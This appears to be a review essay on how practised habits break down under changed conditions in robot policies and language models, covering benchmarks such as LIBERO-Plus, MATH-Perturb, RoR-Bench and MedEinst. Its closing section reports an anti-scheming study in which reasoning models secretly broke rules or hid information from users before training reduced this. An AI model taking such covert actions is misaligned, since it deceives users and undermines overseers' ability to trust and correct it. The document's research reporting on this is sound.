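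These agents were small networks that learned a single game from scratch, so the results matter mainly as a historical demonstration. Newer work suggests that the weakness was not limited to CoinRun. *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence* (2025) tested agents on 32 simplified variations of 17 Atari games they had trained on, and performance fell on most of the variations. These were meant to be easier than the originals, so greater difficulty probably doesn't explain the drop. However, a lower score doesn't show whether an agent lost its competence or pursued the wrong goal.

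### Robot policies on changed versions of practised tasks

Many current robot policies are vision-language-action models. They take camera images and a written instruction, such as "pick up the salad dressing and place it in the basket", and produce movements of a robot arm. Researchers often test them on LIBERO, a set of simulated household tasks. Its test tasks differ from its training tasks only slightly, in where the objects start, so a policy can do well by repeating what it practised.

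In *LIBERO-Plus*, Fei, Wang and colleagues (2025) made seven kinds of change to these tasks and tested ten policies, some of them variants of one another. The table gives success rates, with averages calculated from their results. OpenVLA-OFT is one of the strongest policies on the original tasks, and π0 comes from the company Physical Intelligence.

| Change | Average of ten policies | OpenVLA-OFT | π0 |
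|---|---|---|---|
| None | 91% | 97.1% | 94.2% |
| Camera position or angle | 28% | 59.7% | 15.8% |
| Starting pose of the arm | 31% | 37.2% | 6.6% |
| Image noise | 51% | 76.7% | 79.4% |
| Object layout | 61% | 77.1% | 70.4% |
| Lighting | 61% | 85.8% | 79.6% |
| Wording of the instruction | 65% | 81.5% | 61.0% |
| Background | 68% | 92.4% | 78.5% |

Changes to the camera and the arm's starting pose hurt performance by far the most. Fei and colleagues describe the changes as modest, which fits some of them, such as tilting the camera by 2 to 10 degrees. But they also moved the camera up to twice as far away and swung it around the scene within a cone of up to 75 degrees. A second camera on the robot's wrist helped. After a camera change, the version of OpenVLA-OFT with the wrist camera succeeded 59.7% of the time, compared with 16.8% for a version without it.

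The layout figure combines the effects of adding objects to the table and moving the target object. Several policies coped well with the extra objects but did much worse when the target was in a new place. In *LIBERO-PRO*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) tested OpenVLA, π0 and a newer version, π0.5, all of which had succeeded on more than 90% of the standard tasks. When the researchers changed the positions of the objects in one group of tasks, success rates fell even more sharply, to 0% for OpenVLA and π0 and 38% for π0.5. In some runs they removed the bottle of salad dressing, and the arm still closed on the spot where it usually stood.

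This looks like the CoinRun problem. If an object is always in nearly the same place during training, a policy can succeed without learning to find it. But the widely quoted fall from over 90% to 0.0% applies to the worst changes. Changing an object's appearance or the wording of the instruction often did less harm.

### When the instruction changes

The policies seem robust to new wording, apparently because they pay little attention to the instruction. Fei and colleagues gave OpenVLA-OFT a blank instruction, and its success on one group of tasks hardly changed. When they asked for a different object in the same scene, such as the tomato sauce instead of the alphabet soup, success dropped almost to zero, and the policies still tended to carry out the original task.

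This experiment is the closest of the robot experiments to outcome devaluation. The practised movement is still possible but no longer useful, and the new instruction makes this clear before the robot moves. A planner that understood the instruction would reach for the tomato sauce. The caution from the human experiments applies here too, because a policy that never learned to use the instruction hasn't registered the change. The scene alone then triggers the movement, which is still a habitual response, but the policy has no competing plan for it to override.

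Zhou and colleagues also found that a policy still fetched the salad dressing when the instruction was "xxx". This is weaker evidence of a problem because a meaningless instruction has no correct response, although stopping would usually be safer.

Fei and colleagues' conclusion that almost all the policies ignore their instructions is too strong. New wording would not affect a policy that ignored its instructions completely, but π0 lost 33 points. OpenVLA-OFT also did much worse with a blank instruction on tasks with several stages. It seems more likely that the policies use language when the scene leaves the task unclear and otherwise rely on what usually happens in that scene.

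### More varied training and newer policies

Fei and colleagues also trained a version of OpenVLA-OFT on more than 20,000 successful runs under varied conditions. Its success rate after camera changes rose from 55.6% to 92.8%, but after changes to the arm's starting pose it rose only from 21.7% to 30.3%. The same automated process produced the training runs and the test, so the camera result shows that training on varied viewpoints helps with other viewpoints of that kind, but not that the policy would handle kinds of change absent from its training.

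Fei and colleagues also tested OpenVLA-OFT on combinations of changes. If two changes each leave 80% of a policy's successes intact and act independently, together they should leave 64%. The combinations they tried consistently left fewer successes than this kind of calculation predicts.

Newer policies score much higher. *ΔWAM* (2026) reports 87.8% across all the LIBERO-Plus changes, 2.1 points ahead of π0.5, and 98.2% on the original tasks. When the arm's starting pose was changed, the new policy scored 96.2%, compared with 6.6% for π0. It still had difficulty with new viewpoints and large rearrangements of the objects. The policy was trained on the benchmark's official demonstrations. If those include the altered conditions, as the training runs of Fei and colleagues did, part of the gain comes from training on the kinds of changes being tested. Even so, the 2025 claim that such policies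 collapse when the arm starts in a new pose no longer holds for the best ones.

A single overall score can also hide large differences between policies. *Vision-Language-Action or World-Action?* (2026) applied one training method, JAM, to two existing models and compared each result with a baseline on the same 1,506 tasks. With the first model, Ovis-U1, JAM succeeded on 71 camera tasks that the baseline failed, while the baseline succeeded on only 9 that JAM failed. With the second, Wan, the counts were 31 and 28, which shows no clear difference, and JAM's main improvement was on the arm's starting pose. Someone choosing a policy for a workshop where people often bump the camera would need these separate results.

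### From simulation to physical robots

These robot benchmarks run in simulation, so researchers can repeat a task thousands of times with one known change, which is a good way to find out what a policy relies on. An arm that reaches for a missing bottle is not checking whether the bottle is there, and imperfect simulated physics is unlikely to explain why. A physical robot with equally uniform training would probably develop similar habits.

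The success rates are much harder to carry over to physical robots. A simulator only approximates friction and how soft or slippery objects move in a gripper, and its images differ from those of a real camera. A physical robot may fail for reasons the simulator leaves out, or it may do better because it was trained earlier on images of real scenes. The benchmark's designers also chose how large and how frequent each change would be, and an average over large camera movements doesn't predict how a factory robot will perform after someone knocks its camera by three degrees. Success rates also don't distinguish between a gripper that closes on air and one that knocks a glass off the table.

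One hundred trials per condition would be enough to test whether the largest effects also occur on a physical arm. The margin of error would be at most about 10 percentage points, small enough to detect a drop like π0's from 94% to 16%. Measuring how often a good policy fails in a particular kitchen would take many more trials, in that kitchen or similar ones.

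## Tests in which a language model's practised answer is wrong

A robot arm may still fetch the usual object after the instruction has changed, and people are well known to make the same kind of mistake. Abraham Luchins described it in *Mechanization in Problem Solving* (1942). He told people the capacities of three jars, A, B and C, and asked them to measure out a given amount of water.

If jars A, B and C hold 21, 127 and 3 units and the target is 100, the solver fills B, then pours from it into A once and into C twice, which leaves 127 − 21 − 3 − 3 = 100 units. The same method, B − A − 2C, worked for several problems in a row. Luchins then gave people problems that also had a shorter solution, A − C, and one problem that the practised method could not solve.

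| Capacities of A, B and C | Target | B − A − 2C | A − C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 21, 127, 3 | 100 | 100 | 18 |
| 23, 49, 3 | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| 28, 76, 3 | 25 | 42 | 25 |

Most people who had practised the long method used it on problems like the second one, and many of them failed the third. People who had skipped the practice rarely had trouble with either. The Einstellung effect, named after a German word for a mental set, is the tendency to persist with a practised solution when it no longer fits the problem. Luchins had some people write "Don't be blind" on their papers before the later problems, which helped only some of them.

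Luchins created the habit himself, so he knew which method people had practised. Experimenters seldom know which methods a language model has practised, so they usually take a problem that is common in public writing and that models solve easily, and change it so that the usual method or answer fails. But the altered problem may also be harder than the original, or ambiguous, as some clauses in the re-run of GSM-Symbolic were.

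One small study stayed closer to Luchins's design. In *Is your LLM trapped in a Mental Set?*, Haq, Chhaya and colleagues (2025) gave three models six sums with a shortcut, such as 7 + 5 + 9 = 7 + ?, where the 7s cancel. They presented these sums either alone or after practice on sums without a shortcut, and the practice generally didn't lower accuracy. But three of the twelve answers in the printed key are wrong. For 9 + 7 + 6 = ? + 6, it gives 15 instead of 16. If the researchers marked with that key, a perfect model would have scored 67% on the sums with a shortcut and 83% on those without, which is almost exactly what GPT-4o scored when it reasoned in writing.

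### Familiar tasks with new rules

Some early tests made a language model's practised answer wrong by changing the rules of the task. In *Reasoning or Reciting?*, Wu, Qiu and colleagues (2023) asked GPT-4 and other models of the time to add two-digit numbers in base 9, where each place is worth nine times the one to its right. In base 9, 27 plus 62 is 100, whereas ordinary base-10 addition gives 89. The 7 and 2 add up to nine, so one writes 0 and carries 1, and with the carry the next column also adds up to nine.

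GPT-4 was nearly always right when doing arithmetic in base 10 but much less accurate in base 9. Accuracy also fell when the rules of other tasks changed, such as when a programming language counted list positions from one instead of zero. To check that the models had understood the new rules, they were also asked simpler questions about them, such as which number comes next in base 9.

A wrong answer in base 9 doesn't always come from habit, because models have had far less practice with base 9 than with base 10. An answer of 89 suggests that the model added in base 10, while 101 looks more like a mistake in an unfamiliar calculation. The results are now mainly of historical interest, since they come from models that had not been trained to write long chains of reasoning.

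### Small edits that defeat the old method

For *MATH-Perturb*, Huang, Guo and colleagues (2025) had 12 mathematically trained PhD students edit 279 of the hardest problems from the MATH benchmark, making two versions of each. The simple version can still be solved by the original method. The hard version changes the wording only slightly, but the original method no longer works. Both versions have a new answer, so repeating the original one is always wrong.

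In one original problem, ten people sit around a table, three are chosen at random, and the question is how likely they are to be sitting in consecutive seats. Of the 120 possible groups of three, 10 are consecutive, so the probability is 1/12. In the hard version, the three present in a given order, and the first and third presenters must both sit next to the second. The group must still be consecutive, but the second presenter must also be in the middle. That happens in a third of those cases, so the answer is 1/36.

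Claude 3.5 Sonnet correctly worked out that the three had to be consecutive, then gave the answer to the original problem, 1/12. It solved the new problem in half of 20 attempts, and the researchers attributed 30% of its mistakes to reverting to the original.

| Model | Original | Simple change | Hard change |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1-mini | 94.3% | 95.0% | 78.5% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 92.5% | 91.0% | 78.1% |
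| GPT-4o | 67.0% | 62.0% | 39.4% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 64.5% | 58.4% | 38.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 36.6% | 31.5% | 10.0% |

All 18 models did much worse on the hard versions. The 16.5-point drop reported for o1-mini is from its score on the simple changes. Its drop from the original problems is 15.8 points.

Reliance on practised methods explains only part of the drop, because the hard versions also need more difficult mathematics. A common edit was to raise the degree of a polynomial or make a number too large for trying every case. Huang and colleagues inspected 20 errors by hand and estimated that 40% of o1-mini's errors, and 25% of Claude 3.5 Sonnet's, came from keeping the original problem's method or assumptions. If the 40% share applied to o1-mini's whole drop, it would explain about 6 of the 16 points, though a sample of 20 is compatible with a share anywhere from roughly 20% to 60%.

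These models could not run code, though doing so would have made many of the problems easy. The test would be more informative for a model that could easily do the extra mathematics, because fewer of its errors would come from a lack of skill.

### Puzzles with a changed premise

Using questions that are easy in both versions also reduces the problem of difficulty. *Recitation over Reasoning* (Yan, Xu and colleagues, 2025) introduces RoR-Bench, a benchmark with 158 pairs of written problems in Chinese and 57 pairs about images. The originals are mostly at primary-school level. In one, two cars start 300 km apart and drive towards each other at 60 and 70 km/h, so they meet after 300/130, or about 2.3, hours. In the altered version they drive away from each other, so they never meet.

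OpenAI's o1 solved 86% of the original written problems and 30% of the altered ones, and DeepSeek-R1 fell from 86% to 23%. The average drop across all the models was 52 percentage points. Thirty-two of the altered problems have no solution, and o1 identified only 14% of these as unsolvable. Excluding them would raise o1's score on the altered problems only to about 34%, so they don't account for most of its drop.

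Yan and colleagues report that o1 also failed the car problem in their English translation, but this is weaker evidence because the English wording is ambiguous, while the Chinese is clear. In the translation, the cars "travel in the opposite directions", which is also true of cars approaching each other.

Jang, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Model is Stubborn*, looked at how such errors develop in the written reasoning. One of their puzzles starts from Fibonacci's rabbits, which take time to mature and then produce a new pair every month, so that the number of pairs goes 1, 1, 2, 3, 5, 8. The altered version makes the first pair "permanently infertile", so the population never grows. A reasoning model went wrong as follows:

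1. It considered the literal meaning, under which no rabbits are born, and rejected it as trivial.
2. It reinterpreted "permanently infertile" as "temporarily infertile".
3. This made the pair like the young rabbits in the original puzzle, and the model applied the usual Fibonacci growth.

In its written reasoning, the model changed the problem to fit the familiar solution. Jang and colleagues call this overriding the instruction rather than overlooking it. To separate the two, they had another language model judge whether the first 15 paragraphs of each answer took account of the new condition. The judge found that 96% of answers to the altered puzzles did so for Qwen3-32B, an open-weight model, with reasoning switched on, but only 38% of those answers were correct. Most of the model's errors therefore don't seem to come from missing the condition. The devaluation experiments need the same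 check. The 96% figure may be too high, though, because the judge accepted any passage that resembled part of the reference solution.

The mathematical half of their test set is less trustworthy. It has 84 problems, which a language model proposed and a person reviewed, and three of the six printed as samples have faulty answers:

- One asks which x satisfies (x² + 2x + 1)/(x² − 1) = 2. The key gives 3 and −1, but −1 makes the denominator zero.
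- Another gives 1/36 as the smallest possible value of an expression that can be as small as 1/84.
- A third asks for the least value of a + b when b must be greater than 1. No least value exists, because b can always be a little closer to 1.

A model that solved the first two correctly would lose marks because the listed answers are wrong. Six samples may not represent the whole set, but mistakes like these lower scores on the altered problems and so exaggerate the effect of habit. The four printed puzzles have correct answers. One of them closely resembles a jar problem and asks how to measure 3 gallons when one of the available jugs holds exactly 3 gallons.

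### Conditions that look like mistakes

A model may have a good reason to answer the usual version of a question. Someone who asks when two cars will meet probably means cars driving towards each other, and a teacher might well assume that a pupil who asked the altered question had made a mistake. The most helpful reply would be that the cars never meet as described, but would meet after 2.3 hours if they were driving towards each other.

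Both teams tested this explanation. Yan and colleagues told the models that the problems were guaranteed to be correct and to follow the literal wording. Jang and colleagues tried three hints that there were no typing errors and that the model should follow the instructions as given. The table shows the best result from the three hints.

| Model and problems | Original | Altered | Altered, with the assurance |
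|---|---|---|---|
| o1, RoR-Bench | 86.1% | 29.9% | 41.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1, RoR-Bench | 86.5% | 22.7% | 26.3% |
| GPT-4.5, RoR-Bench | 80.9% | 26.6% | 37.2% |
| Qwen3-32B, AIME | 72.8% | 29.6% | 42.7% |
| Qwen3-32B, MATH | 85.5% | 30.6% | 40.5% |

The assurance helped, so some of the errors were probably attempts to correct a supposed mistake. Most of the gap remained, even for o1, which recovered 11 of the 56 points it had lost. On RoR-Bench, the most successful fix combined the assurance with the original problem and its solution as an example. It raised o1 to 49.4%, still about 37 points below its score on the originals. (In MATH-Perturb, showing the original as an example could make matters worse, because models copied its method.)

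The assurance can also make a model too literal. With the assurance, Gemini 2.0 Pro's score on the original problems fell from 82% to 44%. Yan and colleagues found that models given the assurance often objected to ordinary wording, for instance by questioning what "fair" meant when asked whether a game was fair.

In another of Jang and colleagues' examples, the prompt explicitly ruled out the Tower of Hanoi, a well-known puzzle about moving discs between pegs. The model treated that statement as a typing error and solved the Tower of Hanoi anyway. A model might still doubt a user's assurance that a prompt contains no mistakes, since people are sometimes wrong about this, but that defence is weaker here because the prompt was so clear.

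### A changed detail in a diagnosis

The typing-error explanation is much less plausible when the changed detail is an ordinary fact. Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *MedEinst*, built 5,383 pairs of medical cases using this kind of change. The pairs cover 49 diseases and are based on DDXPlus, a large collection of artificial patient records.

One pair describes a 22-year-old man who smokes and has sudden, stabbing chest pain. He is short of breath, his heart is racing and his blood oxygen is low. A relative has had a collapsed lung. In the control version, the man has had one too, and the correct diagnosis is that it has happened again. In the trap version, he has instead had a blood clot in a deep vein. Such clots can travel to the lungs, so the correct diagnosis is pulmonary embolism, a blocked artery in the lung. Everything else is the same. The model that Chen and colleagues use as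 an illustration diagnosed a collapsed lung both times.

The pairs came from cases in which the records gave the correct disease and its closest competitor almost the same probability. A language model rewrote each record as a patient's account, found the detail that best separated the two diseases, and replaced it with one typical of the competitor. Three other models then judged whether the edited account pointed to the competitor, and a pair was kept only if at least two agreed that it did. Four doctors reviewed 1,500 pairs and found 96.1% of them valid.

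The main measure is the bias trap rate:

trap rate = pairs with the control's diagnosis in both versions ÷ pairs with a correct diagnosis in the control

Gemini 2.5 Pro diagnosed 53.6% of the controls correctly, or about 2,884 cases. In the matching traps, it gave the old diagnosis about 1,756 times, the correct new one about 591 times and some other diagnosis about 537 times. Its trap rate is therefore 1,756/2,884, or 60.9%. The rate covers only cases where the model got the control right, so it excludes those where the model could not recognise the original disease.

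| Model | Controls correct | Trap rate | Traps correct, where the control was correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 53.6% | 60.9% | 20% |
| GPT-5 | 54.3% | 51.9% | 29% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 42.1% | 43.0% | 29% |
| Qwen3-235B | 40.5% | 43.3% | 28% |
| Qwen3-32B | 40.3% | 43.5% | 29% |
| Qwen3-14B | 44.1% | 54.2% | 26% |
| Lingshu-32B (medical) | 27.7% | 54.2% | 22% |
| Lingshu-7B (medical) | 14.9% | 36.7% | 21% |

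The last column, calculated from the published scores, shows that a model can have a low trap rate and still get most traps wrong. Lingshu-7B has the lowest trap rate in the table, but it was right on only 21% of the traps that counted. It mostly avoided the old diagnosis by giving a different wrong one.

Chen and colleagues report no meaningful relation between model size and robustness. The results for models of known size fit this. The trap rate falls from Qwen3-14B to Qwen3-32B and then stays level up to 235B, while for Lingshu it is higher in the larger model. The sizes of GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5 are not public, so the paper's plot uses accuracy on the controls instead, which does not measure size. Chen and colleagues also claim that larger models are more prone to the effect because they have learned common patterns too well. This conflicts with their finding of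 no relation, and Claude Sonnet 4.5's fairly low rate counts against it.

Some failures on the traps may not be Einstellung. Each altered account still contains details that favour the old diagnosis, such as the relative's collapsed lung, and one new fact may not outweigh them. A doctor who saw the young man would probably want a scan before choosing between the two conditions. The doctors' review makes it unlikely that most pairs are faulty, but it is easier to confirm that a diagnosis is appropriate than to pick it from 49 without being told. The written reasoning gives more direct evidence of why a model failed. In over 35% of its errors, GPT-5 never mentioned the decisive detail in its reasoning. In the rest, it mentioned the detail but gave it too little thought or explained it away.

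Chen and colleagues also built a system that makes Qwen3-32B list the evidence for and against each candidate disease. The share of pairs with both diagnoses correct rose from 11.9% to 24.2%, and the trap rate fell from 43.5% to 33.8%. But the system also looked up medical literature and used worked cases from a training set. Much of the gain came from better diagnosis of the controls, which rose from 40.3% to 69.5% correct. Among pairs with a correct control, the system got 35% of the traps right, up from 29% without it.

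### Revising a conclusion during a conversation

A model can also hold on to a conclusion it has just reached. *DERELAB* (Sadhu, Shahad and Marino, August 2026) tested this with invented words, so that no model could answer from memory. A conversation might first state that tools are generally made of titanium and that a "Zibber" is a tool. The model concludes that the Zibber is made of titanium. The conversation then states that the Zibber is an exception, and the model has to answer again. A program computes the correct answer after each new fact.

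The researchers compared a model's accuracy after facts that supported its current "yes" with its accuracy after facts that should have overturned it. On chains of general rules like the one about tools, GPT-5.1 was right about 97% of the time after supporting facts and 3.5% of the time after facts that should have changed its answer. The table gives this gap in percentage points, and the same gap for properties passed down through a hierarchy of categories.

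| Model | General rules | Category hierarchies |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 94 | 25 |
| GPT-5-mini | 67 | 0 |
| Qwen3-32B | 67 | 30 |
| Qwen3-32B with extended reasoning | 1 | 7 |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 60 | 32 |
| Gemma 4 12B | 8 | 18 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 9 | 25 |

Google's Gemma 4 models, released in 2026, still had the problem, although the two larger ones had only a small gap on general rules. MATH-Perturb, RoR-Bench and the study of overridden instructions tested models from early 2025 or before, and the three best-known models in MedEinst date from 2025, so the scores from these tests are a poor guide to the strongest systems of late 2026.

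Models often correctly identified the effect of a new fact but didn't change their main answer accordingly. When a new fact overturned the conclusion, GPT-5-mini correctly answered that it weakened the conclusion 95% of the time, but changed its answer to the main question only 20% of the time. It may have treated an exception as a reason for doubt instead of a refutation. The order of the two questions also affected a fourth Gemma 4 model, which had no gap on general rules when the main question came first but a 26-point gap when that question came second.

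These conversations test whether a model persists with a recent conclusion, which is closer to what Luchins tested than to a test of habits from training. A new fact in a conversation also doesn't look like a typing error, so a model has little reason to ignore it. Someone using an assistant to diagnose a faulty machine would be safer starting a new conversation with all the facts than adding a decisive fact at the end of the old one, though Sadhu and colleagues did not test this.

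## Comparisons of quick answers and step-by-step reasoning under unfamiliar conditions

Some of the models that stuck to practised answers did so after reasoning at length, but those failures don't show whether the models would have done better without reasoning. An experimenter can test this by having the same model answer the same questions with and without reasoning. Many recent models are suitable because users can switch reasoning off or limit its length without changing the model's parameters. If the test includes both usual and unusual questions, the experimenter can also see whether reasoning narrows the gap in performance between them.

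A higher score on both kinds of item doesn't settle this, as some invented results show:

| How the model answers | Usual items | Unusual items | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quick answer | 80% | 50% | 30 points |
| Reasoning, outcome A | 95% | 65% | 30 points |
| Reasoning, outcome B | 88% | 78% | 10 points |

In outcome A, reasoning adds 15 points under all conditions. It is worth using, but the change in conditions lowers the model's score by as much as it does without reasoning. Reasoning makes the model less sensitive to the change only in outcome B.

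The gap in percentage points between usual and unusual items can mislead when scores are high. In outcome A, reasoning removes three quarters of the errors on usual items but less than a third of those on unusual ones, so by that measure it helps more with the usual items. If the quick answers had already been right on 98% of usual items, reasoning could have added at most two points there, and almost any improvement on the unusual items would have narrowed the gap.

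Many comparisons are less controlled than this. An older model and a newer reasoning model differ in their parameters, training data and often size. Training one copy of a model to write out steps and another to answer directly keeps the starting model the same, but the copies receive different training.

Even a well-controlled comparison doesn't show that the content of the reasoning made the difference. Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026) describes growing doubts about whether the written steps show how a model reaches its answer. The computer scientist Subbarao Kambhampati calls these steps "mumblings". Deliberation, in the sense used here, requires the answer to depend on the intermediate results. If Kambhampati is right, a model could score higher with reasoning switched on without deliberating in this sense.

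### Gains on new combinations of familiar steps

The DERELAB conversations about invented words, discussed earlier, tested Qwen3-32B with and without extended reasoning. Extended reasoning removed most of the model's tendency to keep a conclusion that new facts had overturned.

In *Embers of Autoregression* (2024), McCoy and colleagues argued that a model trained to predict text will do better when the correct answer is a likely piece of text, even when the input fully determines the answer. In one of their tests, described in *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (2025), GPT-4 decoded messages written in a simple cipher. It was right 51% of the time when the answer was a likely sentence and 13% when it was an unlikely string of words. McCoy and colleagues also found that GPT-4 did worse on rare versions of a task, such as a cipher with an uncommon shift, than on common ones.

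They later repeated the tests with o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model. It did much better overall but still had more trouble when the answer was unlikely text. The rarity of the task mattered less. GPT-4 and o1 differ in far more than reasoning, so this comparison doesn't show how much of the improvement came from the written steps. Both models are also too old to be a guide to 2026 models.

*Understanding the Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in LLMs* (Liang, Yuan and Zhou, 2026) compares versions of the same small open-weight model, Qwen3-4B, on problems that apply a list of operations to a string of symbols, such as reversing it or removing duplicates. One version learned to write the result of each operation before its answer, a form of chain-of-thought reasoning, and another learned to give only the final answer. The training problems had three operations,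 but the test problems had up to nine.

| Operations in the test problem | With written steps | Answer only |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 99.3% | 75.9% |
| 5 | 95.7% | 30.2% |
| 7 | 88.9% | 11.0% |
| 9 | 79.3% | 5.1% |

When problems grew from three operations to nine, accuracy fell by 20 points with written steps and by 71 points without them. Some loss is inevitable because a longer problem offers more chances for error. If solving a nine-operation problem were like solving three three-operation problems in a row, with the same reliability on each, accuracy would be about 98% with written steps and 44% without. Actual accuracy was lower in both cases, so length itself reduced accuracy, and it did so far more without written steps.

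Liang and colleagues explain the advantage of step-by-step reasoning with a bound on the error. An answer can be wrong only if some step goes wrong, so if each of nine steps fails 1% of the time when given correct intermediate results, at most 9% of the answers are wrong. Their theorem extends this to a more general measure of error. A model can therefore handle an unfamiliar problem if each step is familiar. When the steps themselves come from a shifted distribution, the bound gains an extra term for each step, which weakens the guarantee.

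The steps also need to contain enough information. In the original format, the model recorded the current string and the remaining operations. When Liang and colleagues removed that explicit record from the steps, average accuracy on seven-step problems fell from 85.4% to 67.6%.

*Outcome-Based RL Provably Leads Transformers to Reason* (2026) reports a similar result for a model trained by rewarding correct final answers. After training only on problems that needed at most four steps, the model could solve problems that needed up to eleven.

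Results are less consistent for unfamiliar conditions other than longer problems. *Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context* (2026) gave Google's Gemini models tasks that depended on patterns defined in the prompt, then removed their reasoning chains. Without them, the Pro model consistently did worse, but the smaller Flash model sometimes did substantially better.

### The claim that chain-of-thought is a mirage

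Zhao, Tan and colleagues (2025) are much more pessimistic. In *Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?*, they argue that written reasoning reproduces patterns from the training data and breaks down even under moderate shifts. To know exactly what was in that data, they trained language models from scratch on short strings of letters. The tasks used two operations. One replaced each letter with the one 13 places along in the alphabet, so ABCD became NOPQ. The other moved the first letter to the end, so ABCD became BCDA. Each problem combined two operations, and the models wrote the intermediate string before the answer.

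The models got the whole chain right every time on combinations from training. When they had trained on three of the four possible combinations and were tested on the fourth, they got 0.01% right.

The errors suggest what the models had learned. Some had practised replacing the letters first and then moving the first one, and the test reversed the order. Their final answers were always right, but their intermediate strings were always wrong. This is possible because the order makes no difference to the result:

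- Replace, then move: ABCD → NOPQ → OPQN
- Move, then replace: ABCD → BCDA → OPQN

A model would produce this pattern if it ignored the new instruction and carried out the practised sequence. The pattern is a clear case of a habitual response written out as reasoning.

It is much less clear that the result applies to large language models. The blogger Sean Goedecke, a critic of the paper, points out that its strategy relies on training a very small model, with about 600,000 parameters. The paper's revised version partly answers the objection about size. It includes models with up to 3 billion parameters trained from scratch and reports similar trends after fine-tuning Llama3-8B and Qwen3-14B on the same kind of problem.

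A more serious objection seems to be that the training was too narrow. Training on only three combinations of two operations does little to teach a model that it can carry out each operation separately. Liang and colleagues, who don't present their work as a reply, gave their model more to learn from. In one experiment, they left an operation out of all multi-step training problems but kept it in single-step ones. When the missing operation was reversal, the model with written steps still solved 87.1% of nine-step test problems, compared with 5.5% for the answer-only model. In the worst case, duplication, it solved 66.7%. Their model had also been trained on a great deal of text before the experiment, so that training, the single-step practice or both could explain why their result differs from Zhao and colleagues'. Whatever the explanation, the result shows that models using written reasoning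 need not fail on new combinations.

Zhao and colleagues' own fine-tuning results support the same conclusion. Their models quickly learned a previously unseen transformation when about 3 in every 20,000 training examples showed it. This is evidence against a deep inability to use the steps, although it is consistent with their claim that the training data matter.

Their theoretical argument adds little. They prove that error in a new setting is at most the training error plus a term that grows with the difference between the training and new distributions. This upper limit leaves room for a model to fail after a shift but doesn't imply that it will. When the two distributions have nothing in common, the limit is twice the largest possible error, so it doesn't exclude any level of performance.

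The main experiments also don't compare chain-of-thought reasoning with direct answers. Even if chain-of-thought reasoning fails on unfamiliar problems, direct answers may fail sooner, as they did in Liang and colleagues' study.

### Questions that reasoning makes worse

Reasoning can also lead a model to answer incorrectly when its immediate answer would have been right. Bogdan (2026) tested this in *Free Energy Heuristics* with 31 questions meant to have no determinable answer, including forecasts of one-off events and questions about invented entities. The correct choice was always "cannot be determined". Another 14 questions, on arithmetic and probability, served as controls. Seven models answered each question under five instructions, which ranged from answering directly to reasoning with no set length.

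The models recognised unanswerable questions 77.1% of the time when they answered directly, 66.5% when they reasoned in at most three steps, and 62.1% when they reasoned without a limit. Brief reasoning therefore accounted for most of the decline, and removing the limit lowered the rate by only another 4.4 percentage points. Accuracy on the controls changed by less than two points.

The overall harmful effect of reasoning passed a test that Bogdan had registered before collecting the data, but the effect varied between models. It was clear in three Qwen2.5 models. The results for GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5 pointed in the same direction, but neither was conclusive alone. Reasoning helped Phi-3.5, one of the weakest models. In a stricter analysis that let the effect of reasoning differ from question to question, the probability of an overall harmful effect was 93.5%, just short of the 95%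 that the main test required.

A bigger difficulty is that the same answer was correct for all 31 questions. If reasoning makes a model less likely to abstain, its score will fall even if it is no worse at telling answerable questions from unanswerable ones. The controls can't show whether this happened, because they asked for definite numbers. A better check would have used similar-looking questions that offered the same option but had an answer. Some of the answers are also debatable, since a careful forecaster often has a reason to favour one outcome of a one-off event. The study is good evidence that reasoning makes some models abstain less, which can matter a lot to a user, but weaker evidence that it makes them worse at identifying unanswerable questions.

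Kou, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Entertain, then Cancel*, found a different drawback of thinking. They asked models what a speaker believed, changing only whether thinking was switched off or on. People who hear that some boys play usually conclude that not all of them do, although "some" is still logically true if every boy plays. With thinking on, Qwen3-8B's share of everyday readings like "not all" fell from about 39% to 11%. Answers about "or" also shifted away from the everyday reading, "one or the other, not both".

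Of 40 open reasoning models, 30 became more literal about at least one of the two words, and four moved the other way. GPT-5's everyday readings of "some" fell by about 21 points between its lowest and highest settings. This tendency is common but not universal. DeepSeek-V4 moved towards the everyday reading, and the direction of Claude Sonnet 4.6's change depended on the format of the question.

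To see when the change happened, Kou and colleagues interrupted the models' reasoning and asked for an answer. The models often gave the everyday reading early and dropped it later. When Qwen3-8B was limited to 128 tokens of reasoning, it gave the everyday reading of "some" 37 points more often than it did without reasoning. The rate fell below the no-reasoning level only with budgets longer than 512 tokens.

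The literal reading of "some" isn't always a mistake. A logician may want it, but a person planning meals who hears that some guests are vegetarian probably doesn't. Thinking also helped Qwen3-8B where the meaning depended on context, raising its accuracy by 17.5 points on one set of indirect answers and by 10.7 points on figurative language. The sentences with "some" were ordinary, so the experiment doesn't directly test unfamiliar conditions. It shows the opposite failure to the Einstellung effect, because deliberation replaced a habitual reading that suited the situation.

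### Trained conduct in unfamiliar situations

A model's trained behavior, like its problem-solving, has to carry over to requests that nobody anticipated. A model that has only seen examples of refusals may learn to associate refusing with certain words. In *Deliberative Alignment*, Guan, Joglekar and colleagues at OpenAI (2024) instead taught models the text of written safety rules and trained them to reason about those rules before answering. In principle, the model can then apply a rule to a request unlike any in its training.

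Some of the results support this. Models whose safety training used only plain English requests also handled harmful requests well when people wrote them in other languages or disguised them in a code. The requests took a new form, but the harms were familiar, so this seems closer to combining known steps than to judging a new kind of harm.

In *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025), Schoen, Nitishinskaya and colleagues at Apollo Research and OpenAI trained two reasoning models, o3 and o4-mini, on rules against covert actions, such as secretly breaking a rule or hiding relevant information from a user. Across more than 180 test environments that differed from the training ones, the rate of covert actions fell from 13% to 0.4% for o3 and from 8.7% to 0.3% for o4-mini.

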